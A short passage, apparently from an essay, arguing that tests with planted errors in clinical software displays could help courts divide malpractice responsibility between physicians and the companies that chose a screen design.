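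Tests with planted errors could help courts divide responsibility. In malpractice cases, courts consider what a reasonable physician would have done, and these tests show what physicians do with a particular display. A common mistake can still be careless, as when most physicians in Biro's study missed the child's ketoacidosis although the symptoms were there to read. But if most physicians miss an error on one screen and most catch it on another, the company that chose the first screen should share the responsibility.
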